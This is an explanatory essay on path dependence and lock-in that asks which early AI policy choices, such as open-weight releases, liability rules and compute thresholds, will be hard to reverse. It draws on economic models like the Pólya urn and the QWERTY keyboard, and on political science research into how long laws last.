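# Which early AI policy choices will be hardest to reverse: path dependence and the record of the 1990s internet

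## What lock-in means and which AI rules are in question

Path dependence is a process in which earlier choices change which later outcomes are likely. Scholars of economics, history and law use the idea to explain why some technical standards and statutes last for decades, even when few people would choose them again, while others disappear within a few years. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies are now making their first choices about it, and some of those choices are much harder to reverse than others.

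In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a large language model (an AI system that generates text), and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and models. Microsoft could delete only its own copy. 404 Media judged in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that the model could now effectively never disappear from the internet.

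The other event came on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump began a second term and revoked Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government and needs no vote in Congress. *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Biden's order required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety to share safety test results with the government before releasing them. The revocation is one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It immediately halted work on implementing the requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

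### Lock-in and irreversibility

An act is irreversible when nobody can undo it, however much money or effort they spend. Publishing WizardLM 2 was irreversible because nobody could find and erase every copy. Lock-in is a weaker condition and probably much more common. A locked-in choice can be reversed, but doing so would take more money or effort than those able to do it are willing to spend.

The difference matters in practice because lock-in can end when the costs of change fall or someone becomes willing to bear them. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes such a case, though without using the term. American buses, buildings and sidewalks had long kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect, and were expensive to change. In the 1970s disabled people organized and made the exclusion a public issue, and designers and builders began to redo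 many kinds of structures. The structures were no easier to alter than before, but people had become willing to pay more to alter them.

Switching cost is what users, firms or governments must spend to move from one option to another. A company that has built its customer service around one AI model has to rewrite software, repeat its tests and retrain staff before it can use a different one. For Trump, the switching cost of dropping Biden's order was close to nothing. The government as a whole had more to do, because agencies had spent over a year acting on the order. According to Bloomberg Government, for example, it had prompted the creation of the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department. When Trump revoked the order, he therefore instructed two White House directors to review everything agencies had done under the orders listed in the revocation, and to rescind, replace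 or amend it where appropriate. This is path dependence without lock-in, because a rule can disappear in a day and still leave behind offices and working habits that affect what the next government does.

A default is the rule or practice that applies when nobody makes a new decision, and it need not be a law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain AI models up to 30 days before their release. Submission is voluntary, but Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that some industry representatives think it risky to release a model without the review. In mid-October, when the government had still not published the framework for these reviews, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. If each large company submits its models because the others do, review before release will become the default even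 though no statute requires it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in differently. They examine whether AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human could let institutions survive for millions of years. They call a feature of the future locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. If five outcomes each had a one-in-five chance before some event, and one of them had a 95% chance after it, then by their definition the event locked that outcome in, however hard it would be to reverse.

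Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours, so a feature is not locked in merely because people at the time feel sure of it. They also allow for something to be stable against everything except the decisions of particular people. They count human extinction as a lock-in event, so their term covers irreversible acts as well as states that are merely too difficult to leave.

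For AI rules over a few decades, the cost-based meaning is more useful because it identifies who would have to pay for a reversal and how much. How far a decision reduces uncertainty about the outcome is still a good check on it. The question of whether outsiders would have the model was settled within hours of Microsoft's researchers publishing their file. A careful observer would have learned little from Biden's signing of the order about whether American developers would still be reporting test results in 2030, because a successor acting alone could cancel the duty. The 2024 Republican platform promised to do so.

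### Choosing early and choosing blind

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to make good early choices about a technology. While the technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge illustrated this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, with the automobile. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

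Control gets harder for social reasons as much as technical ones. People and institutions adjust their behavior to the technology, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. By the time anyone knows which controls would be desirable, these groups are in a position to obstruct them, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts the problem. (Economists have formal models of part of this process, in which an option gains value as more people choose it.)

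WizardLM 2 is an extreme case. Microsoft lost its chance to keep control of the model within hours of publication. At that point nobody had shown that the model was harmful, but the researchers had not finished checking. Cars took decades to reach a comparable point, and even then governments could still regulate fuel and exhaust.

The dilemma is a tendency, though, and Collingridge proposed remedies for it. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. One was to keep several technical options available, so that society does not come to rely on any single one. Another was to prefer corrigible decisions, meaning ones that people can correct once they discover an error. Collingridge's arguments also favor systems of many small units over a few very large ones that depend on specialized and expensive infrastructure.

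Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may be knowledge about a class of similar decisions, which can be available even when knowledge about the technology at hand is not. Decisions about the internet in the 1990s are one such class. Legislators, regulators and engineers had to set rules for liability, speech, taxes, encryption, tracking and addresses when few people could say what the network would become, and three decades later it is possible to see which of those rules held. The internet and AI differ in many ways, but comparing them is better than guessing from first principles.

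Winner argued in the same year, much as Collingridge did, that societies have by far the widest choice when they first introduce a technology. Choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, until "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". Winner put more emphasis than Collingridge's dilemma does on how the people present at the start differ in power and in awareness of what they are deciding.

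Winner also separated the decision to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its design. His main example is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody appears to have planned this. Yet Winner reports that the later addition of electronic sorters changed the machine's effects on wealth and power in the state's agriculture. Together with the rebuilding for disabled people, this suggests that "vanishes" is too strong a word, because some flexibility survived the first commitment, although later changes cost more.

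An early rule about a new technology does not necessarily last. Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Winner likened new technologies to legislative acts that set a framework for generations, but legal commitments vary more in how long they last than this comparison implies.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, took Winner's claim as a reason to study the first congressional debates on AI. In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The hearings alone cannot show how much those witnesses influenced the law, and there was little law to influence. Shepardson notes that Congress had still not passed guardrails for AI development when Trump took office.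 But when a legislature does not act, the existing defaults stay in place and people begin to build on them.

### Four defaults that are still open

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risks after a release as irreversible. In December 2026, developers in the United States still largely decide by default whether to publish their weights. The White House's vetting plan exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Zhou found no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, but did find narrower measures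 such as procurement bans, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, but the rule that permits the release can be changed. Congress could restrict future releases, and sources cited by Xinhua say that exempt open-weight models may face review later if their abilities jump. Neither step would bring back files already in circulation, so each month under a permissive default can add irreversible releases, even if the default itself remains easy to change.

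Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. It determines whether the loss from a faulty or misused AI system falls on the developer, the business that deployed it, the user or the victim. Developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. As of December 2026, Congress has not settled who pays, so American courts rely mainly on general state law about negligence and defective products.

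A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties apply. It lets regulators identify the largest models before anyone has measured what they can do. Biden's order required companies to share information if their systems met a certain threshold (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and that duty ended with the order. As of December 2026, compute thresholds remain in European Union and state law, while the federal vetting plan selects models by their performance on tests of hacking ability.

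An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying goods or sending messages. Leach quotes Google and IBM marketing that describes agents as able to pursue goals and interact with the outside world for their users. A bank or shop that deals with an agent may want to know that it is software, who made it and whose instructions it is following. As of December 2026, no general federal rule requires agents to disclose this, and companies and standards bodies are still working out how they could.

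The political setting is also unsettled. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but several states have active AI laws, some of which pending federal bills would override. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Democrats win House, take control of Congress* (2026), and will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump will still be president and can veto what they pass. In the European Union, the AI Act is in force, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

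## How increasing returns make an early choice hard to leave

Economists have modeled one reason why early choices become hard to change, which they call increasing returns. The more often people have chosen an option, the more useful it is to the next person. A telephone is more useful when more people own one, and a widely used technique tends to improve because its users discover its faults. The basic models are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show roughly how soon it becomes too late to choose differently.

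### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn is a simple model of increasing returns. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same color, and repeats this many times. Each draw makes that color more likely on the next draw.

Suppose the first three draws are all red, which happens one time in four. The urn now holds four red balls and one black, so the red share has risen from 50% to 80%. If the three reds come instead after 100 draws that split evenly, the urn goes from 51 balls of each color to 54 red and 51 black, and the red share rises from 50% to only 51.4%.

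The early shift also tends to last. On average, the long-run share of red equals its current share. Red has about a 94% chance of being the majority color in the long run if the first three draws are red, but about a 62% chance if those three reds come after 100 evenly split draws.

The share of each color in a Pólya urn always settles, but it can settle at any value. *Path Dependence* (Page 2006) notes that one run may end at 80% of one color and another at 63%. The urn therefore explains how market shares can freeze, but not how one option drives out the other, which requires stronger feedback.

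### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983; published in a journal in 1989) replaces the balls with people who choose for a reason. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. When an adopter's old machine wears out, the adopter takes whichever new technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of the adopters lean toward A and half toward B, and they arrive in random order.

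For someone who leans toward A, let *a* be the value of A when nobody else has it, *b* the value of B when nobody else has it, and *r* the gain from each earlier adopter. If *n*<sub>A</sub> people have already chosen A and *n*<sub>B</sub> have chosen B, then A is worth *a* + *r n*<sub>A</sub> and B is worth *b* + *r n*<sub>B</sub>. This person abandons A once

*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*) / *r*,

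or in words, once B's lead exceeds the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. The same rule, with the letters exchanged, holds for people who lean toward B.

If the preference gap is 10 and the gain per adopter is 0.5 for both groups, the barrier is a lead of 20 adopters. As long as neither technology is more than 20 ahead, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one at random, as if by coin toss. Once A is more than 20 ahead, people who prefer B also buy A, so every later sale goes to A.

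A random walk of this kind needs on average about 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions to reach the barrier. About half of all runs finish within 300 adoptions, and about one in ten is still open after 800. If the network effect is twice as strong, with a gain per adopter of 1, the barrier falls to 10 and the average time in which the choice is open falls to a quarter, or about 100 adoptions.

In Arthur's model, adopters decide one at a time. If they came in blocks of ten that all chose alike, as the staff of a large company or government department might, the barrier of 20 would be only two blocks away, and the market would reach it after about four blocks, or 40 adoptions. The model's unit of time is the adoption, not the month, so a technology that spreads quickly has a short open period in calendar time.

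Suppose, with the same numbers, that a government favors B and pays everyone who adopts it a subsidy of 5, half of the preference gap, from the first day. A then needs a lead of 30 to win over B's supporters, while B needs a lead of only 10 to win over A's. B's chance of taking the market rises from 50% to 75%. If the government waits until A is 100 ahead, the market is already locked in and a subsidy of 5 has no effect. Even the people who like B best would need a subsidy of more than 40 to choose it, and that figure rises by 0.5 with every further sale of A.

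Arthur drew much the same advice from the model. A government with a clear favorite should support it from the outset, because small subsidies don't help an option that has already lost, and large ones may drive out the winner. He was less sure that governments would know which option to favor. Eventual returns are hard to estimate early on, and keeping many unproven options going is expensive.

An early lead does not lock in a technology that gets worse as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Adopters then move toward whichever option is less used, and the two options share the market regardless of the order in which people adopted them.

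The model simplifies by assuming that adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve, that they ignore what later adopters will do, and that nobody owns either technology or sets its price. Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from extra users level off. He thought that lock-in would probably be more likely if people choosing between standards anticipated what later adopters would do, because a widespread belief that A will win can be enough to make it win.

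### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard layout. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter tended to jam when a typist struck keys in rapid succession. Sholes moved the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce the jamming, and the arms maker Remington took on production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival manufacturers had found ways to prevent jamming, and some used a layout called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

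Touch typing began in the late 1880s, and the first touch typists learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. According to David, three conditions then locked QWERTY in. First, an office needed typists who knew the layout of its machines, so the value of the machines and the value of the typists' training depended on each other. Second, the more typists knew QWERTY, the cheaper it became to run an office on it. Third, typists who had learned one layout could not easily learn another, whereas a manufacturer could rearrange its keys at little cost. So between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

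David also made the stronger claim that the industry had standardized on the wrong system. His main evidence was a layout that August Dvorak, an education researcher, patented in the 1930s. David wrote that in US Navy experiments during the 1940s, the gain in speed from Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence for this claim. They also described the problems with the Navy study in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the study measured the two groups differently. It used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four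 and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was a Navy officer at the time and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

Later tests were much less favorable to Dvorak. In January 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, announced a trial of the keyboard. Within months it decided to stay with QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists in the trial needed 100 hours to regain their old speed on the new layout, and switching showed no benefit. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, eight experienced QWERTY typists typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards and were 4.0% faster on Dvorak's.

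If retraining takes 100 hours and the eventual gain is 4%, a typist who switches to Dvorak's keyboard saves a little over two minutes per hour and makes up the lost time after about 2,600 hours of typing, which is more than a year of full-time work. A beginner, however, would get the 4% without retraining, so one would expect a fair number of beginners to choose Dvorak if nothing else mattered. Few people have ever adopted it, which suggests that compatibility with everyone else's keyboard still matters.

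### Was it a mistake, and did anyone know?

The keyboard dispute led to a more general question about when lock-in is a problem. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people end up with the worse option even though they knew of a better one that was feasible.

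Liebowitz and Margolis accept that harmless persistence and honest mistakes are common. They regard a mistake as a market failure only if it was known and avoidable, and they think such mistakes are rare because anyone who sees the better option can profit by getting people to adopt it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B would be better for everyone if enough people chose it. If a company owned B, it could pay the first customers to join and recover the money from later ones.

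Their main case is the home video recorder, which Arthur had used as an example of luck deciding a market. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA started selling VHS recorders, which could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. A two-year lead did not protect Betamax from a rival format that buyers preferred and its owners were willing to spend money on.

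A defender of Arthur's model could answer that Betamax had not yet passed the barrier, or that longer tapes moved the barrier by widening the preference gap. Either answer may be right. But as long as nobody can measure the barrier in advance, the model fits an early lead that fails about as easily as one that lasts.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David argued that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics presumed and usually quite different. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives another answer, that an old technology can be an equilibrium without being efficient. No single user gains by switching alone, even if all would gain by switching together. A standard's survival is therefore poor evidence that it is the best available.

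Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) changes the account of where QWERTY came from, using about 600 letters, patents and other documents from Sholes's circle and an analysis of the typewriter's mechanism. Neighboring typebars were likely to jam when their letters came one after the other in a word. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, such pairs occur 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was a deliberate, near-optimal design for the machine of its day.

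This is a serious objection to the idea that chance picked an inferior keyboard, but a weaker one to lock-in, because the layout has long outlasted the jamming problem. Arthur had described this pattern in 1983 as the most common in practice: people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. He gave the narrow gauge of British railroads and the American color television system as examples.

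The argument about efficiency matters less to the question of which choices will be hard to reverse than it did to the economists. Both sides agree that QWERTY lasted, and a rule can be hard to change whether or not it was a mistake. Collingridge was worried about honest mistakes that later become hard to correct.

### Page's corrections to the theory

Scott Page, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, criticized the theory. He used variations on the urn to show that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other, though many scholars treat them as nearly the same thing.

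Increasing returns don't always make the outcome depend on early choices, because one option's returns may be so much stronger that it wins from any starting point. Page thinks this happened with cars. Around 1900 electric cars at first outsold gasoline cars, and every type of car became cheaper and better supported as more people bought it. But most Americans lived in the countryside, where gasoline was easy to deliver and electricity was not. Page writes that if history ran a million times, gasoline would probably win almost every time. Arthur was more inclined to attribute gasoline's victory to chance, at least over steam, and suggested that steam engines might have turned out better with equal development. Such disagreements are hard to settle because history ran only once.

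An early choice can have lasting effects even without increasing returns. Page describes an urn with four colors in which drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one, while green and brown are paired in the same way. Each draw makes the drawn color less likely next time, but the early draws still decide which pair dominates in the long run. Institutions can support each other in the same way, so that each lasts because of the other even though neither becomes more valuable when others copy it.

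Page also found that the order of draws does not matter in the Pólya urn, although scholars often use it to illustrate path dependence. Drawing three reds and then a black leaves four red balls and two black, as does drawing a black and then three reds, and each sequence has a probability of one in 20. Early draws are still important because they change the odds for all the later ones. But if we know how many balls of each color are in the urn now, knowing the order in which they arrived does not help us predict later draws. Order matters only if the effects of a choice change with its age, for example because smaller institutions grow up around an old one and make it harder to replace.

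Page's most useful argument for policy is that QWERTY's path dependence arose because buying one kind of typewriter discouraged people from buying another. Increasing returns, in his view, only exaggerated the effect. He imagines a salesperson going door to door with two kinds of typewriter, each of which becomes more valuable as more people own that kind. If buying one kind does not make the other less attractive, people who can afford it eventually own both, and it does not matter which sold first. Early sales shape the final outcome only when buying one makes people less likely to buy the other, because they have little use for a second typewriter or no time to learn a second layout.

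A law often rules out alternatives more completely than a product does. A computer can store files in several formats, but a court needs one answer about who pays for a particular injury. Page adds that money, space and a president's political capital are limited, so one project can crowd out another even if nobody objects to either.

He also states the conditions under which history stops mattering in the long run. The system must have a finite number of possible states, the odds of moving between them must stay the same over time, and there must be some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other. A system that meets all three conditions settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it began. An irreversible act, such as the publication of WizardLM 2, breaks the last condition because no route leads back to the state before it.

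### What the models can predict about policy

These models are more useful for identifying when a choice will become hard to change than for predicting what people will choose. An observer of Arthur's market who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take over, but not which one, and can also tell that a small push will have the most effect before either side has a large lead. Anyone applying this to a real policy would want to know how much each new user adds to the value of an option, how strongly people prefer the alternatives, and whether they can use two options side by side. Nobody has good numbers for these quantities for most AI rules, so figures such as 400 adoptions show how the quantities are related and are not forecasts.

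The models are also little help in predicting whether the winner will be a bad choice. David himself wrote that the QWERTY story was only illustrative and could not establish how much of the world works this way. Liebowitz and Margolis's optimism has limits too, because it depends on owners who can profit from a better standard, and nobody owns a liability rule or a reporting threshold. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) say that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets, but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

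There is reason to expect something similar outside markets. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) argued that institutions help people form consistent expectations of one another, and that an organization's internal codes and channels of communication resemble durable equipment. A compliance department that has learned one set of reporting rules is rather like a typist who has learned QWERTY. The political scientist Paul Pierson has applied increasing returns to politics more broadly.

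But a government, unlike typists, can make everyone switch on the same day. That removes the problem of nobody wanting to move first, so strong network effects among users do not by themselves make a law permanent. They matter more where no single authority can order the change, as with the format of internet addresses. Where an authority does exist, a reversal also depends on how many people have to agree to it, and neither the urn nor Arthur's market includes anyone with the power to refuse.

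## Why laws outlast the majorities that passed them

Courts can block a change in the law. In 1932 a wide majority of voters in Washington state approved an income tax, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down. The court has held since 1933 that the state constitution does not allow one. Washington's voters have also rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in the last century, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026). Neighboring Oregon does tax income, and the economist Freitas-Groff (2023) suggests that the two states differ because of choices they made nearly a century ago.

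In March 2026 Washington's governor signed a tax on households that make more than $1 million a year. In November voters refused to repeal it, as Law360 reported in *Wash. Voters Reject Repeal Of Tax On Millionaires*. Opponents have sued, and the state Supreme Court will probably have to decide in the next year or so whether the 1933 precedent, which has outlasted almost everyone who voted in 1932, still holds.

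### How a law builds its own support

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that increasing returns are unusually common in politics and often harder to reverse there than in markets. He gave four reasons, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical state law requiring licensed auditors to inspect every large company's AI systems once a year.

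One reason is that political action is mostly collective. A favorable law benefits everyone on the winning side, including people who did nothing to get it passed, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Setting up a group is expensive, and people tend to join only if they expect others to, but an existing group is much easier to keep going. The auditing firms in the example have an obvious reason to form an association, while each company that dislikes the audits loses only a little and would have to organize from nothing. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's history of American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades.

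Many political institutions bind everyone. A company can't opt out of a law requiring audits the way it can leave a bad supplier, so people adapt to the law. Universities start courses for auditors, insurers ask to see audit certificates, and legislators mention the certificates in other statutes. The investments, contracts and habits that people build because they expect a rule to stay are called reliance. As reliance grows, the rule becomes harder to repeal.

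People with authority can use it to get more. If the legislature lets auditors run the licensing board, the auditors can tighten the entry requirements, charge higher fees and spend some of the money on lobbying. Similarly, according to *Elections have big consequences that last for decades*, legislators who win very close races often win re-election repeatedly. They also keep voting as they did at the start of their careers, even if their moderate districts disagree with many of their positions.

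The last reason is the opacity of politics, which has no equivalent of price or profit to show whether a policy is working. If AI accidents fall after the audit law passes, the audits may have helped, or developers may have built better systems. If accidents rise, the auditors can argue for stricter audits. Pierson adds that when results are this unclear, people tend to take in information that confirms what they already think and filter out the rest.

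A law changes who organizes, what they want and what they can do, and so it changes the politics of repealing it. Political scientists call this policy feedback.

Pierson also thought that politics lacks some of the correctives that markets have. Customers can leave a bad company for a competitor, but voters have no rival legislature to switch to. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to address the long-term financing of Social Security, the federal pension program. Stockman reportedly declined to waste "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem," which he placed in 2010. Repealing the audit law would face the same difficulty, because the auditors would lose their jobs before the next election and most of the savings would come after it.

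Pierson's example of a government making everyone switch at once is Britain's move to the metric system, which he considered a modest case because the switching costs were fairly low. A government can set the date on which an audit law ends, but that doesn't help people who spent three years training as auditors.

### Veto points and precedent

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to block a change in the law. A federal statute in the United States has to pass the House, the Senate and the president, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Suppose that repeal required the consent of three bodies, and that each was as likely to favor it as to oppose it, independently of the others. All three would agree only one time in eight. (Real votes are far from independent, because members of a party tend to vote together.)

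The veto points that make laws hard to repeal also make new ones hard to pass. Even with control of Congress, Democrats will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to pass an AI statute. By contrast, the next president could revoke Biden's executive order on AI without anyone else's approval.

Legislators sometimes deliberately make laws harder to reverse because they expect their rivals to win a later election. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, noted that they can often shut their opponents out only by shutting themselves out too, so "they purposely create structures that even they cannot control". Pierson's examples of very high barriers to change are the unanimity requirements in the European Union and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution.

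Courts also make laws persist through stare decisis, the doctrine that judges should follow earlier decisions. *Path Dependence in the Law* (Hathaway, 2001) identifies three kinds of path dependence in this doctrine. The first is increasing returns, where each decision makes similar later ones more likely. The second resembles biological evolution, in that law changes in bursts but has to build on what already exists. The third is sequencing, where the order in which cases reach a court can affect the resulting rule.

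To see this effect of order, suppose three judges have to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. They can choose strict liability (the developer always pays), negligence (the developer pays if it was careless) or immunity (the developer never pays). Judge Adams ranks the rules in that order. Judge Brown prefers negligence, then immunity, then strict liability. Judge Clark, who dislikes case-by-case inquiries into carelessness, prefers immunity, then strict liability, then negligence.

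The same three judges, with the same opinions, can reach opposite results depending on which case comes first. If the first case is between strict liability and negligence, strict liability wins by two votes to one, and precedent rules out negligence. Immunity then beats strict liability by two to one in a later case, so developers never pay. But if the first case is between negligence and immunity, negligence wins, then loses to strict liability in the later case, so developers always pay.

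Judges can overrule precedents, but Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for change depends on how many other parts of the law rely on a rule. Precedent may also stop judges from noticing that a rule is out of date. Hathaway points out in *The Path Dependence of the Law* that a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the decision, and so less reason to look for changed conditions. She concludes that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. The law on a fast-changing technology seems like a good candidate, although companies would then find it harder to predict what they will owe.

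### Rules that change without a repeal

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) opens with the British House of Lords, which began in the thirteenth century, when kings informally consulted the great landowners. The House survived the arrival of democracy, but Parliament ended its power to block most bills outright in 1911 and removed most of the hereditary members in 1999.

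Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways in which rules change. In displacement, a new rule replaces the old one. In layering, legislators keep the old rule and add new ones, as American states do when they pass AI laws on top of general negligence law. In drift, a rule's text stays the same, but its effect changes because the world changes. A compute threshold drifts if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. In conversion, the people who apply a rule turn it to a new purpose, for example when a court uses product law written with machinery in mind in a case about a chatbot.

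Displacement and conversion are more likely where opponents have few ways to block change, and layering and drift are more likely where they have many. When change is easy to block, a law may therefore keep its wording for decades while doing less and less of what it was passed to do. Counting the laws still on the books is an incomplete measure of how long laws last, because it misses both drift and conversion.

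### What happened after 800 close votes

Pierson's argument is mostly theoretical. The best direct evidence on how long policy choices last comes from *Persistence in policy*, a study Freitas-Groff wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford. According to the abstract, he traced what happened to more than 800 U.S. state policies decided in close referendums since 1900. A referendum counted as close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

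Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would mix up the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. But a measure with 50.4% of the vote and one with 49.6% had almost the same support, and rain on election day might have reversed either result. Which of them passed is close to random, so a large difference in what happens to them later is probably an effect of passing. Lee, Moretti and Butler used the same reasoning to study close US House elections in *Credibility and Policy Convergence* (2002).

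Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that later became law did so within the first few years or decades, and the gap changed little after that.

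Advocates who lose narrowly often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities that narrowly rejected a land-preservation referendum later held about 0.5 more referendums than those that narrowly passed one. These repeat attempts reduce the measured effect of the first vote. Freitas-Groff estimated a larger effect, around 60 points, when comparing a successful campaign for a policy with no campaign.

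Freitas-Groff found that a policy's impact made no difference to its persistence, which suggests that old policies don't survive because they are too trivial for anyone to repeal. He measured impact with his own ratings and with official forecasts of what the policies would cost or raise. The effect was larger when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, because legislators often delete such policies from the statute books. The results were also similar across subjects and for policies of the left and the right.

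Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in votes in Congress, in foreign referendums, and in other researchers' data on laws that state legislatures passed, though these samples are much smaller and cover fewer years than the data on state referendums. He has also pointed to research showing that presidents repeal executive orders even less often. The quick repeal of Biden's AI order may therefore have been unusual, although we can't tell from a low repeal rate whether another president would have issued the same order anyway.

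The 100-year figure rests on votes from before the mid-1920s, because later policies were not yet a century old when Freitas-Groff finished his study. Close votes may also differ from lopsided ones. In his simulations, the effect of passing, measured 100 years later, was about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because such policies are more likely to pass eventually. Neither point seems large enough to change the main result that a narrow vote usually still matters decades later, for reasons current public opinion doesn't explain. According to Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, this implies that many policies are out of line with social welfare. If a few hundred votes cause two near-identical proposals to be treated differently for a century, at least one of the outcomes is hard to defend on its merits.

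### Fading attention

Freitas-Groff explains this persistence more simply than Pierson does. A question usually gets onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and people leave the policy alone whether it passed or failed. He found no sign that voters' opinions shift after a policy passes, or that a policy gains supporters as it ages.

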